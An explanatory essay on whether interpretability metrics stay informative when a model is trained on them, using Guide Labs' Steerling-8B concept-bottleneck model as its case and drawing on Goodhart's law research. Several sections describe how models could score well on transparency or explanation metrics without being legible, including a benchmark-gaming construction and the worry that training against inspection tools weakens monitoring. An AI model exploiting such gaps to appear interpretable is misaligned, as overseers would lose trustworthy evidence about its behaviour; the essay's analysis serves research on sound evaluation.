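# When transparency metrics double as training objectives

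## Transparency metrics and how they become training objectives

A transparency metric is a number meant to show how well people can understand what an AI model computes. Most modern models are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can find the reason for a particular answer by reading the program. Researchers in interpretability, the field that works on this problem, have mostly looked inside networks that were already trained for traces of concepts a person would recognize. Others train a model from the start to detect named concepts and use them to reach its answer, and they report metrics for how well it does both.

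If developers train a model to score well on a measure of its own transparency, the score will probably go up, but it is not obvious what the higher score is evidence of. Steerling-8B, a language model released by Guide Labs in 2026, is a well-documented case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports its training objectives, its transparency metrics and several of its failures together. Ideally, the metrics would track whether the model is legible, meaning that a person can correctly say what it is using and predict what it will do.

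### Losses, hidden states and logits

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, whether or not the developers intended the resulting change. When a loss is a sum of several terms, training lowers the total, and it can let one term get worse if another improves by more.

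A model can lower its loss by memorizing the training examples. To check whether it has learned something more general, developers measure its loss on a held-out set of examples that were not used in training. These usually come from the same source as the training examples and have labels from the same annotator (the person or model that marks each example with its concepts).

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarizes the token there and its context. In Steerling-8B the list has 4,096 entries. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying the hidden state entry by entry with a list of weights belonging to that token and adding up the results:

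$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y$$

Suppose the hidden state had only two entries, 2 and 1. A token "wing" with weights 3 and −1 would get a logit of 5, and a token "stone" with weights 0 and 1 would get a logit of 1. A higher logit means a higher probability. If these were the only two tokens, "wing" would have a probability of about 98 percent. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, anyone who can split the hidden state into parts can calculate how much each part contributed to the logit.

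The parts of interest are concepts, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines as pairs of a variable that the model computes with and a description that people read. The model may consistently use a variable even when its description is wrong or incomplete.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older design and gave it its current name. To decide whether a photograph shows a bird, an ordinary network goes straight from the pixels to the answer. A concept bottleneck model has a narrow layer in the middle, with one variable for "has wings" and one for "has a beak". The first part of the network, $g$, computes these two values from the photograph, say 0.9 and 0.8. The last part, $f$, predicts "bird" from those two values alone.

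Training such a model takes photographs with three labels each (wings, beak, bird) and two losses. The concept loss compares the middle numbers with the wing and beak labels. The answer loss compares the final output with the bird label. In the version that trains everything at once, the model minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. With λ at zero the middle variables can hold anything that helps with the answer, and the names "wings" and "beak" are decoration. As λ grows, the result approaches what one would get by first training $g$ on the concept labels alone and afterwards fitting $f$ to its outputs.

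Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their jointly trained model got about 3 percent of the attributes and about 20 percent of the species wrong, while an ordinary network got 17.5 percent of the species wrong. A second set of models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The design's appeal is clearer here, because a doctor who disagrees with a concept value can overwrite it and watch the grade change. When the researchers replaced two of the ten values with ones radiologists had recorded, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

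The idea was slower to reach language models. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) found only a few attempts, and said one obstacle was that someone has to label every training example with its concepts. Someone also has to choose the concepts, and if another language model does this, part of the process again depends on a system whose workings nobody can inspect. Guide Labs took this approach, using a language model to name the more than 33,000 concepts in its library.

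### The property and its proxies

Legibility depends on a model and the people looking at it, whereas attribute error is calculated from the model and a file of labels. An error of 3 percent may be good evidence of legibility, but it is a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for the property people care about. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a medical example of how the two can differ, in which a system optimizes patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will stick to the treatment.

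Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability by whether people can understand what a system explains or shows to them, which implies that evaluating it should at some point involve people. They ranked kinds of evaluation by cost. The most expensive studies test real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Less expensive studies give lay people a simplified task. The least expensive method involves no people and scores the model on a formal criterion that serves as a proxy for interpretability, such as how few variables the model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this method most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the criterion, but they also accepted it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Once researchers have chosen a proxy, they wrote, "the challenge is squarely an optimization problem".

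Most of the field seems to have gone straight to optimization without first testing explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned evaluation by people. Only 128, or 0.7 percent of all the papers collected, reported a human study. The search would miss studies described only in the body of a paper, so the true share is surely higher, but even a tenfold undercount would put it at only 7 percent.

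Unchecked proxies can fail in specific ways. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for studying finished models, is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one idea. Researchers grade it on how accurately it rebuilds the hidden state and how few features it needs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can do well on both measures and still produce features that mix several meanings or change from one training run to the next. Researchers usually test a feature's label by checking whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active, but a vague label may pass that test for a hundred features without distinguishing between them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found a collision rate of 82.1 percent in one set of labels,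 even though domain experts had written them with ample time and data.

In these examples, the proxy was imprecise even before training. Training on a proxy can make it less reliable, because measures tend to stop being good measures when they become targets (Goodhart's law).

### Four ways a metric becomes a target

The simplest way to turn a transparency metric into a training objective is to put it in the loss, so that every training step optimizes it. Madsen and colleagues train Steerling-8B on a concept loss, then report the same formula, computed on held-out text, as a measure of how well the model detects concepts. The labels for that test come from the same source as the training labels.

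A metric can also shape a model without appearing in any loss, when developers compare several settings or checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different moments in training) and keep the one that scores best. Koh and colleagues picked λ partly by concept accuracy on held-out data. Guide Labs compared two schedules for how often training should feed the model correct concept labels in place of its own guesses. It kept the one under which concept variables matched their names better, at about 3.7 out of 5 against 2.6 (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). This kind of selection influences a model far less than a loss term does, because choosing between two runs can pass on at most one bit of information about the metric. It is also much easier to overlook, because it doesn't appear in the published loss.

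A metric can also enter training through the labels. Many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that gives the scores. If the judge also produced the model's training labels, training has already pulled the model toward the judge's tendencies, including any mistakes. For Steerling-8B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct tagged the sample texts, named the concepts and later rated how well the concept variables fit those names. The ratings could still be accurate, but if Mistral uses "risk" in an odd sense, this evaluation is unlikely to reveal it.

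Lastly, a metric can become a training objective after a model fails it, when developers add the test, or something close to it, to the next stage of training. Guide Labs tested steering, which means changing a concept variable while the model runs to see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Some concepts never responded at any strength, so the company added two losses that reward the response. This is sensible engineering, since a model that responds to steering is more useful. But a pass now shows mainly that the new losses worked, whereas before the change it would have shown that ordinary training had, as a by-product, produced concept variables that control the output.

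### Five claims a score might support

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. There are at least five possible conclusions, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

1. Fit to the labels. On the training examples, the "has wings" variable is high where the label says wings and low where it does not. A low concept loss in training establishes this and nothing beyond it.

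2. The same fit on new text, or new photographs. Held-out data can establish this, within limits. Koh and colleagues note that a skewed held-out set will give high marks to a model that has latched onto a coincidence. They tested the danger by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, tying each species to one kind of place in training and reshuffling the places for the test. Models trained on those pictures got about 7 percent of the attributes wrong, where models trained and tested on the ordinary photographs got about 3 percent wrong.

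3. Agreement with people. The variable is high where a person, looking independently, would say that the concept is present. This differs from fit to the labels whenever the labels differ from what people see. In the bird data the researchers cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows had black wings, every crow did. A model could match such a label perfectly on a photograph in which no wing is visible.

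4. Causal use by the model. Changing the variable changes the output in the way its description predicts. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a concept off a finished model's hidden states, and a probe can succeed even if the model ignores the information it finds. A strict bottleneck rules that out for the concept layer as a whole, since the answer has to pass through it. Whether each variable acts as its name suggests is still an open matter, because it may carry information that the name does not mention, a fault known as concept leakage.

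5. People's ability to predict the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test called forward simulation, in which people receive an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns this into a score: the share of correct predictions on held-out cases with the explanation, minus the share without it. If people guess right 60 percent of the time unaided and 75 percent of the time with the explanation, the score is 0.15. The subtraction matters, since much of what a model does is easy to guess anyway. So does the content of the explanation: one that gives the answer away would score well and teach nobody anything about how the model works.

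A model can satisfy a later claim while failing an earlier one. For example, a variable with the wrong name may still drive the output. Satisfying an earlier claim doesn't guarantee the later ones either. In the x-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced the last part of the network, $f$, with a simpler one. Concept accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting concepts by hand helped less, and they could not say why. They concluded that accuracy on concepts and on answers was not enough to tell how well interventions would work. Similarly, causal use doesn't guarantee that people can predict what a model will do. A model could use thousands of correctly named concepts, each exactly as its name suggests, and combine them in ways that no one can follow.

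## Steerling-8B, a model scored on what it was trained to do

Guide Labs trains for transparency because it thinks explaining a model after training is unreliable. Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text. Madsen and colleagues argue that there is no particular reason for such a model's internal states to divide into ideas a person would recognize, yet the usual methods of explanation assume they do.

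Probes can find information that the model doesn't use, and the features of a sparse autoencoder can change between training runs. Another method removes a word from the input and measures how the output changes, but something has to replace the word, and a replacement that never appeared in training may distort the output in ways unrelated to the missing word. A model can also write an explanation of its answer, but ordinary training doesn't tie that explanation to the computation that produced the answer.

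Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside, so a correct explanation of one can be false of the other. To address this, Guide Labs sets the list of concepts, and the method of assigning credit to them, before training starts. People can then describe every resulting model in the same vocabulary, although two models might still use their "risk" variables differently.

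These are mostly arguments that the usual methods lack a guarantee, and Madsen and colleagues grant that each method could succeed in a given case. So it matters what training for transparency guarantees instead.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a given kind of explanation, if its training procedure meets five conditions:

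1. Nativeness. The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement. The explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the output. If it credits a concept with 0.8 of a logit, removing the concept should lower the logit by 0.8, within some tolerance.
3. Validity. Training has prepared the model for the interventions. If a test blanks out words, the model must have learned to handle blanks.
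4. Interpretation. The description of each variable accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage. The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

A developer can secure nativeness and agreement largely through the layout of the network. Interpretation is harder because it depends on what each variable encodes after training. Labels and losses can push a variable toward its description, but they can't guarantee that the two will match.

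Madsen and colleagues describe this as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. In Steerling-8B, the concepts come after 32 layers of ordinary computation. If those layers activate "risk" for a bad reason, the explanation will correctly show that "risk" raised a logit but omit the bad reason. The conditions also don't require that a person can predict what the model will do, since agreement requires only that a calculation can predict the effect of an edit.

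### How the model splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the blanks within a block in any order. Its training helps with validity, since the model was trained on many masked tokens and a mask is therefore a familiar way to represent a missing word.

After the 32 layers have computed the hidden state $h$, a concept module rewrites it as a sum:

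$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from 33,732 supervised concepts, which the model learned to detect from labels (Guide Labs calls them "known"). The second, $\hat u$, comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned without labels ("unknown"). The last, $\varepsilon$, is the residual, which neither set of concepts accounts for.

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which changes from token to token, and an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that stays the same. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

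$$\ell_y = \ell_y^{\text{sup}} + \ell_y^{\text{disc}} + \ell_y^{\text{res}}$$

The three terms come from the supervised concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. Each is the product of one part of the hidden state with the token's weights, so the supervised term is $\hat k^\top W_y$.

In the earlier toy example, the hidden state was (2, 1) and the token "wing", with weights 3 and −1, got a logit of 5. Suppose a supervised concept "birds" has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.8, so it supplies (1.6, 0) of the hidden state. Discovered concepts supply (0.2, 0.7), and the residual is (0.2, 0.3). Then "birds" contributes 4.8 to the logit of "wing", the discovered concepts contribute −0.1, and the residual contributes 0.3. Setting only "birds" to zero would lower the logit by 4.8, so for edits at this layer, a concept's contribution agrees exactly with the effect of removing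 it.

In one example, a user asked a chat version of the model whether to put all their savings into one stock. The top concepts behind part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", but also "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The finished model uses up to 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts at each token, so a complete explanation of one logit can have 160 entries plus the residual.

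The split is exact only because the module calculates the residual by subtracting the two concept parts from the hidden state. The three parts therefore add up to $h$ whatever the concepts are. If the activation of "birds" had been 0.1, the residual would have made up the difference and "wing" would still have had a logit of 5. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer of the finished model receives the same input as it would without the concept module. To make the model use the concepts in its predictions, training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later.

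*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design with no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs at small scale and kept the residual. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with it. Random guessing gets 25 percent.

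There is some evidence that the finished model doesn't rely heavily on the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual made only a small difference on several benchmarks. However, that test left in place the discovered concepts, which outnumber the supervised ones three to one and have no labels from training that explain their meaning.

### Where the labels came from

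Training the supervised concepts required labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to make one.

The pipeline started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million chunks, usually a few sentences each. The language model Mistral-Small gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags. For example, a passage about finding rare Pokémon in a video game got "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

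Atlas then grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left a little over 33,000 concepts.

Guide Labs labeled the whole training corpus by training a much smaller annotator to predict which concepts a chunk contains, then running it on about 11 billion chunks. The annotator's vocabulary of 33,732 labels consists of about 33,606 content concepts, 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts and medicine for 8 percent, which reflects the mix of documents. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the concepts describe what a text is about. Such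 labels are useful for detecting that a model is drawing on investment advice, but probably less useful for detecting that it is flattering the user.

The quality of the labels also fell at each step. Mistral, used as an LLM judge, rated how relevant labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the annotator's predictions on held-out chunks averaged only 2.94, where 3 means a concept is moderately present. People who rated small samples of the tags and derived concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge, so these averages may be a little low. Still, when Madsen and colleagues write of "ground-truth" concepts in training, they mean the annotator's predictions.

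### Four losses and teacher forcing

Pretraining, the first stage, uses 1.2 trillion tokens and minimizes the sum of four losses, weighting the three concept-related losses equally. The language modelling loss trains the model to predict the masked tokens. The concept loss trains the supervised concept variables to match the annotator's labels. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after the correctly labelled concepts are subtracted, which leaves less for the residual. The independence loss penalizes discovered concepts that repeat information from the supervised ones.

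These losses can conflict. Early in training, the model predicts concepts poorly, and the language modelling loss would push the concept variables to encode anything that helps predict tokens, whether or not it fits their names. Guide Labs counters this with teacher forcing, feeding in the true labels in place of the model's predictions.

Suppose the annotator has labelled a chunk "dessert" and "shopping", but the model assigns activations of 0.3 to "dessert", 0.1 to "shopping" and 0.6 to "weather". Under teacher forcing, the supervised part of the sum includes "dessert" and "shopping" at full strength and leaves out "weather". The output layer therefore learns to predict words from the labelled concepts instead of adapting to the model's mistakes.

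Pretraining always used the true labels at first, then used them about half the time from its midpoint on. Mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, lowered that share to zero because the model has no labels when it is in use. The discovered concepts have no labels at all, so for them pretraining sometimes used the exact remainder of the hidden state instead.

Guide Labs evaluates the result with four metrics. The table shows how each is related to training.

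| Metric | What it measures | Better score | Connection to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Concept detection: how well supervised concept variables match the labels | Lower | Is itself a training loss |
| Concept independence loss | Separation: how little supervised and discovered concepts duplicate each other | Lower | Is itself a training loss |
| Concept contribution | The share of a prediction credited to concept variables and not to the residual | Higher | The reconstruction loss pushes it up by shrinking the residual |
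| Known concept alignment | Label agreement: how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name, according to an LLM judge | Higher | Not directly supervised, according to Madsen and colleagues |

Madsen and colleagues included known concept alignment to see whether the design had benefits beyond those they optimized for, so it's potentially the most informative of the four. However, Guide Labs chose its teacher forcing schedule partly for the better alignment score. One of the two losses that mid-training added for steering also resembles the metric, since it rewards the model for raising the probability of words typical of texts with the steered concept's label. But alignment was already 3.73 out of 5 before mid-training and only 3.77 afterwards, so the new loss can't explain much of the score.

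### Do the scores improve with scale?

The main claim about these metrics is that they get better as models grow. To test it, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with the concept module at four levels of compute, from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, with four to six model sizes at each level. They did this for diffusion models and again for ordinary models that write from left to right. To each metric they fitted a curve of the form

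$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is compute, $e$ is the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, and $A$ and $\beta$ determine how far away it starts and how fast it closes the gap. The sign is plus where lower scores are better and minus where higher scores are better.

All four metrics improved with compute in both families. The curves explained between 50 and 73 percent of the variance, so models trained with similar compute still differed considerably. Madsen and colleagues then extended the diffusion curves to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much training compute as the largest small-model budget.

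| Metric | Predicted at 8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The predictions were fairly good for an extrapolation this long. Contribution and alignment were slightly below the curve, and independence was better than predicted. Madsen and colleagues conclude that larger models become easier to understand, "under the metrics we measure".

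The independence score was 1.91 at the end of pretraining, already better than predicted. Mid-training, which used a revised independence loss among other changes, lowered it to 1.55. More than half of the margin by which the final score beat the prediction therefore came from a change in the training recipe.

The trends also depend on the stage of training. In a final phase, each small model switched to its own concept predictions and used fewer concepts at a time. Compute explained about 1 percent of the variance in the diffusion models' concept loss and 14 percent in their independence loss before that phase, and about 65 and 80 percent after it. Earlier work by Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection "stays flat across model sizes". They used a different metric, how reliably the model ranks passages containing a concept above passages without it, so both results can be right.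 But the claim that detection improves with scale seems to depend on both the metric and the stage of training.

Steerling-8B's pretraining is another reason for caution. The model's concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Its independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, to about 2.7, even though the model kept receiving more compute. Madsen and colleagues attribute this rise to heavier masking and less teacher forcing, so the training schedule can apparently outweigh the benefit of extra compute.

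All the models share the same concept library, so the concept module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say that the module's large share inflates the small models' language modelling losses. It may also worsen their transparency scores, in which case some of the improvement in larger models would come from the module making up a smaller share of the parameters.

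The study can't show that Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model, because all four metrics require a concept module, which ordinary models lack. Steerling-8B performs reasonably well on capability. It averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, which used about twice the compute, and 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B, which used about 16 times as much.

### Outside assessments

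All of these transparency scores come from Guide Labs. An independent test by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, was less favourable. They tried to correct the model's mistakes in medical triage by changing its concepts, but did no better than with concepts chosen at random. The concept library may have suited the task poorly, since most of it has nothing to do with medicine, although they described it as consisting of medical concepts.

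Another criticism, made by simulus in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, is that the concept loss "could make the model appear interpretable" without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. simulus did not test this. The linear output layer addresses part of the objection, since editing a concept there changes the logits by a known amount. But when nobody edits anything, the residual compensates for errors in the concept variables, so a model could in principle display sensible concepts while the residual determined most of its output. simulus called the approach an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the same tools that people use to inspect it.

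## Does optimizing a metric destroy its value as evidence?

The suspicion behind simulus's criticism applies to any transparency metric that developers also train on. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. A high score is evidence that a model is legible only to the extent that an illegible model would be unlikely to get one.
2. Training raises the score by whatever route is easiest.
3. Some routes to a high score bypass legibility.

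If all three are true, training on a metric makes illegible models more likely to score high, and a high score becomes weaker evidence.

Suppose 100 models are legible and 100 are not. Before developers train on the metric, 90 of the legible models and 10 of the illegible ones score high, so a high-scoring model has a 90 percent chance of being legible. After they train on it, 90 legible models still score high, but the number of illegible models that do so rises to 60. A high-scoring model now has only a 60 percent chance of being legible.

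The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{legible}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{illegible}\mid\text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{legible})}{P(\text{illegible})} \times \frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{legible})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{illegible})}$$

The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is. Training lowered it from 9 to 1.5, and at 1 the score would provide no evidence. No model became less legible in this example, since 100 of the 200 were legible throughout. The percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require a set of models whose legibility was known by other means.

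### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar wording about measures and targets came later, from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated four mechanisms that people had discussed under one name.

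The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. The metric equals the property plus some noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the size of this effect. If the property $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, a model with the score $\hat x$ has an expected property value of

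$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = E[X] + (\hat x - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose legibility averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 80 then has an expected legibility of 50 + 30 × 100/125, or 74. If training gives models new ways to score well that are unrelated to legibility, the noise grows. If its standard deviation rises to 20, a score of 80 corresponds to an expected legibility of only 56.

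Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected legibility, so regression alone can't make optimization harmful. But optimization did cause harm in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where researchers trained language models to score highly on one scoring model and used a second to stand in for the truth. The second model's scores rose at first, then fell as training continued. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which the metric reaches values where its old relationship to the property no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A transparency metric could have the same problem if researchers checked it against human judgement only on ordinary models, then trained new models to scores that no ordinary model reaches.

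In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the property. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching students anything. A less obvious example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Students' scores on two tests may both rise, but one score will probably predict the other less well than before.

The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that colonial authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. For transparency metrics, the most likely such party at present is a developer who wants to publish a good score. The other three variants don't require anyone to intend the failure.

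Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention: selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, but the causal variant requires intervention. Guide Labs selected a teacher forcing schedule partly by its label agreement score, and it intervened on concept detection by including the concept loss in training. The formula above describes selection, so it probably understates the effect a loss term can have.

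### A metric can stop informing while the property improves

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that optimizing a metric doesn't necessarily ruin the thing it was supposed to measure, although Goodhart's law is often taken to mean that it does. They write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, look only at cases where the metric exceeds some threshold, and examine what happens as the threshold rises.

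In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the weak case, it never exceeds some level below its maximum. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising toward its maximum, but its correlation with the metric among the top scorers falls to zero, so the metric is still a good target but no longer a good way to compare the best models.

The benign case occurs when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. With the first set of numbers above, raising an already high threshold by one point raises expected legibility by about 0.8 points. But as the threshold rises, the models above it have more similar scores, and the differences between them are increasingly due to noise. So if training pushes every model to a high score, raising the threshold doesn't fully restore the metric's value.

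The problem can be much worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not very rare. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from an extremely good model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

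For a transparency metric, a heavy tail would correspond to an easy shortcut that raises the score enormously. No one can tell from the mathematics whether a given metric has such shortcuts. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

### Scores that rise while explanations stay the same

Premise 1 is close to a definition of evidence. Premise 3 needs an example, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) constructs one using explanations that highlight the words in a text that supposedly led a model to its answer. One common metric for these explanations, comprehensiveness, is the model's confidence in its answer on the full text minus its confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. If a model is 70 percent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 percent confident without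 the highlighted words, the score is 0.3. A high score is supposed to mean that the highlighted words mattered.

The researchers then added a second network that detects when words are missing from a text. The combined system gave the original model's answer for intact reviews but reported zero confidence in that answer when the highlighted words were missing, which would raise the score in the example from 0.3 to 0.7. On a set of film reviews, one highlighting method's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The system's answers to intact reviews were as accurate as before, and the explanations were typically the same. With the second network, words highlighted at random scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it.

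This shows that a model can score highly on a metric by means unrelated to legibility. It doesn't show that training would produce this behaviour, because the researchers built it in on purpose. Guide Labs' validity condition also makes this trick harder. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so a model that gave bad predictions whenever words were missing would have a higher language modelling loss.

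Preventing one way of gaming a metric can leave others available. Hsia and colleagues also examined metrics that use a separate evaluator, trained on texts with words missing. They got optimal scores with schemes that encode the answer in the choice of highlighted words, as if highlighting a full stop meant "positive" and a comma meant "negative". Such an explanation would not help a reader understand why the review was positive.

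### Does training take the bad route?

Premise 2 is the easiest to overstate. Training favours easy solutions, but the easiest one may be legible. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, points out that an intervention has to be very robust if the model can do well on the task only by breaking it. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning the acceptable way. For Steerling-8B, the question is whether the model can match the label "dessert" across billions of passages by some easier method than detecting talk of dessert. There may not be a much easier method for an ordinary topic like this, but a few telltale phrases might be enough to get most of the "flattery" labels right.

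Accuracy is also a training objective, yet people still treat accuracy on held-out examples as useful evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the goal includes doing well on others. Testing on held-out examples addresses this problem directly.

The same reasoning makes Steerling-8B's held-out concept loss good evidence that its concept variables match the annotator's labels on new text. But a held-out set removes only the error that comes from a limited sample. Suppose the annotator tags every mention of a crane as "birds", including cranes on building sites. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, and a model that has learned the mistake scores better than one that hasn't. Bad labels distort accuracy scores too, but correct answers are usually close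 to what people want from an accurate model. Legibility depends on more than matching labels, so there are more ways for a model to score well without being legible.

Another objection to the argument is that some metrics measure part of legibility itself. If a legible model is one whose predictions come mostly from nameable variables, then a model with a higher concept contribution is by definition closer to being legible, however it was trained. The exact split of Steerling-8B's logits is an even clearer case, because it follows from the algebra of the output layer and training cannot make it false. But the objection applies only to the part of legibility that the metric captures by definition. A high concept contribution doesn't indicate whether the concepts are named correctly, and a person who relies on wrong names will predict the model's behavior badly.

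The most important objection is that training may create the structure it rewards. Guide Labs makes this its main argument for its approach. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company complains that the usual methods explain "a model that was never trained to make the explanation itself valid". It sees training on transparency as the reason to expect an explanation to be valid.

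Guide Labs expects training to change how many models are legible as well as how many score high. Suppose that, in the example with 200 models, training makes 160 legible instead of 100, while 90 percent of legible models and 60 percent of illegible ones score high, as before. Then 144 legible models and 24 illegible ones score high, so a high scorer has an 86 percent chance of being legible, nearly as high as before anyone trained on the metric.

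However, someone who knew only that the model came from this training process would already be 80 percent confident, and the score adds only six points. The 80 percent has to rest on other evidence, such as tests with people or measurements that training didn't target. A developer who cites the high score as the reason to believe that training worked is assuming what the score was supposed to establish. So training for transparency may be a good way to get a legible model, but it makes it harder to tell from the trained metric whether the training worked.

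### Is the concept loss a forbidden technique?

The label that simulus applied to Steerling-8B comes from a rule by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Under this rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method it uses to reach that output or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Mowshowitz's reason is that people use the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. The rule grew out of a worry about training models against monitors. Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized this worry as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

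Taken literally, the rule forbids the concept loss, because it trains variables inside the model that people will later inspect. The reason behind the rule applies less well, since the concept loss rewards the model for showing that a passage is about dessert, and the model gains nothing by concealing it. The likelier danger is that the model learns a shortcut that matches the labels. Part of the reason still applies, because people checking the model can no longer treat its match to those labels as independent evidence.

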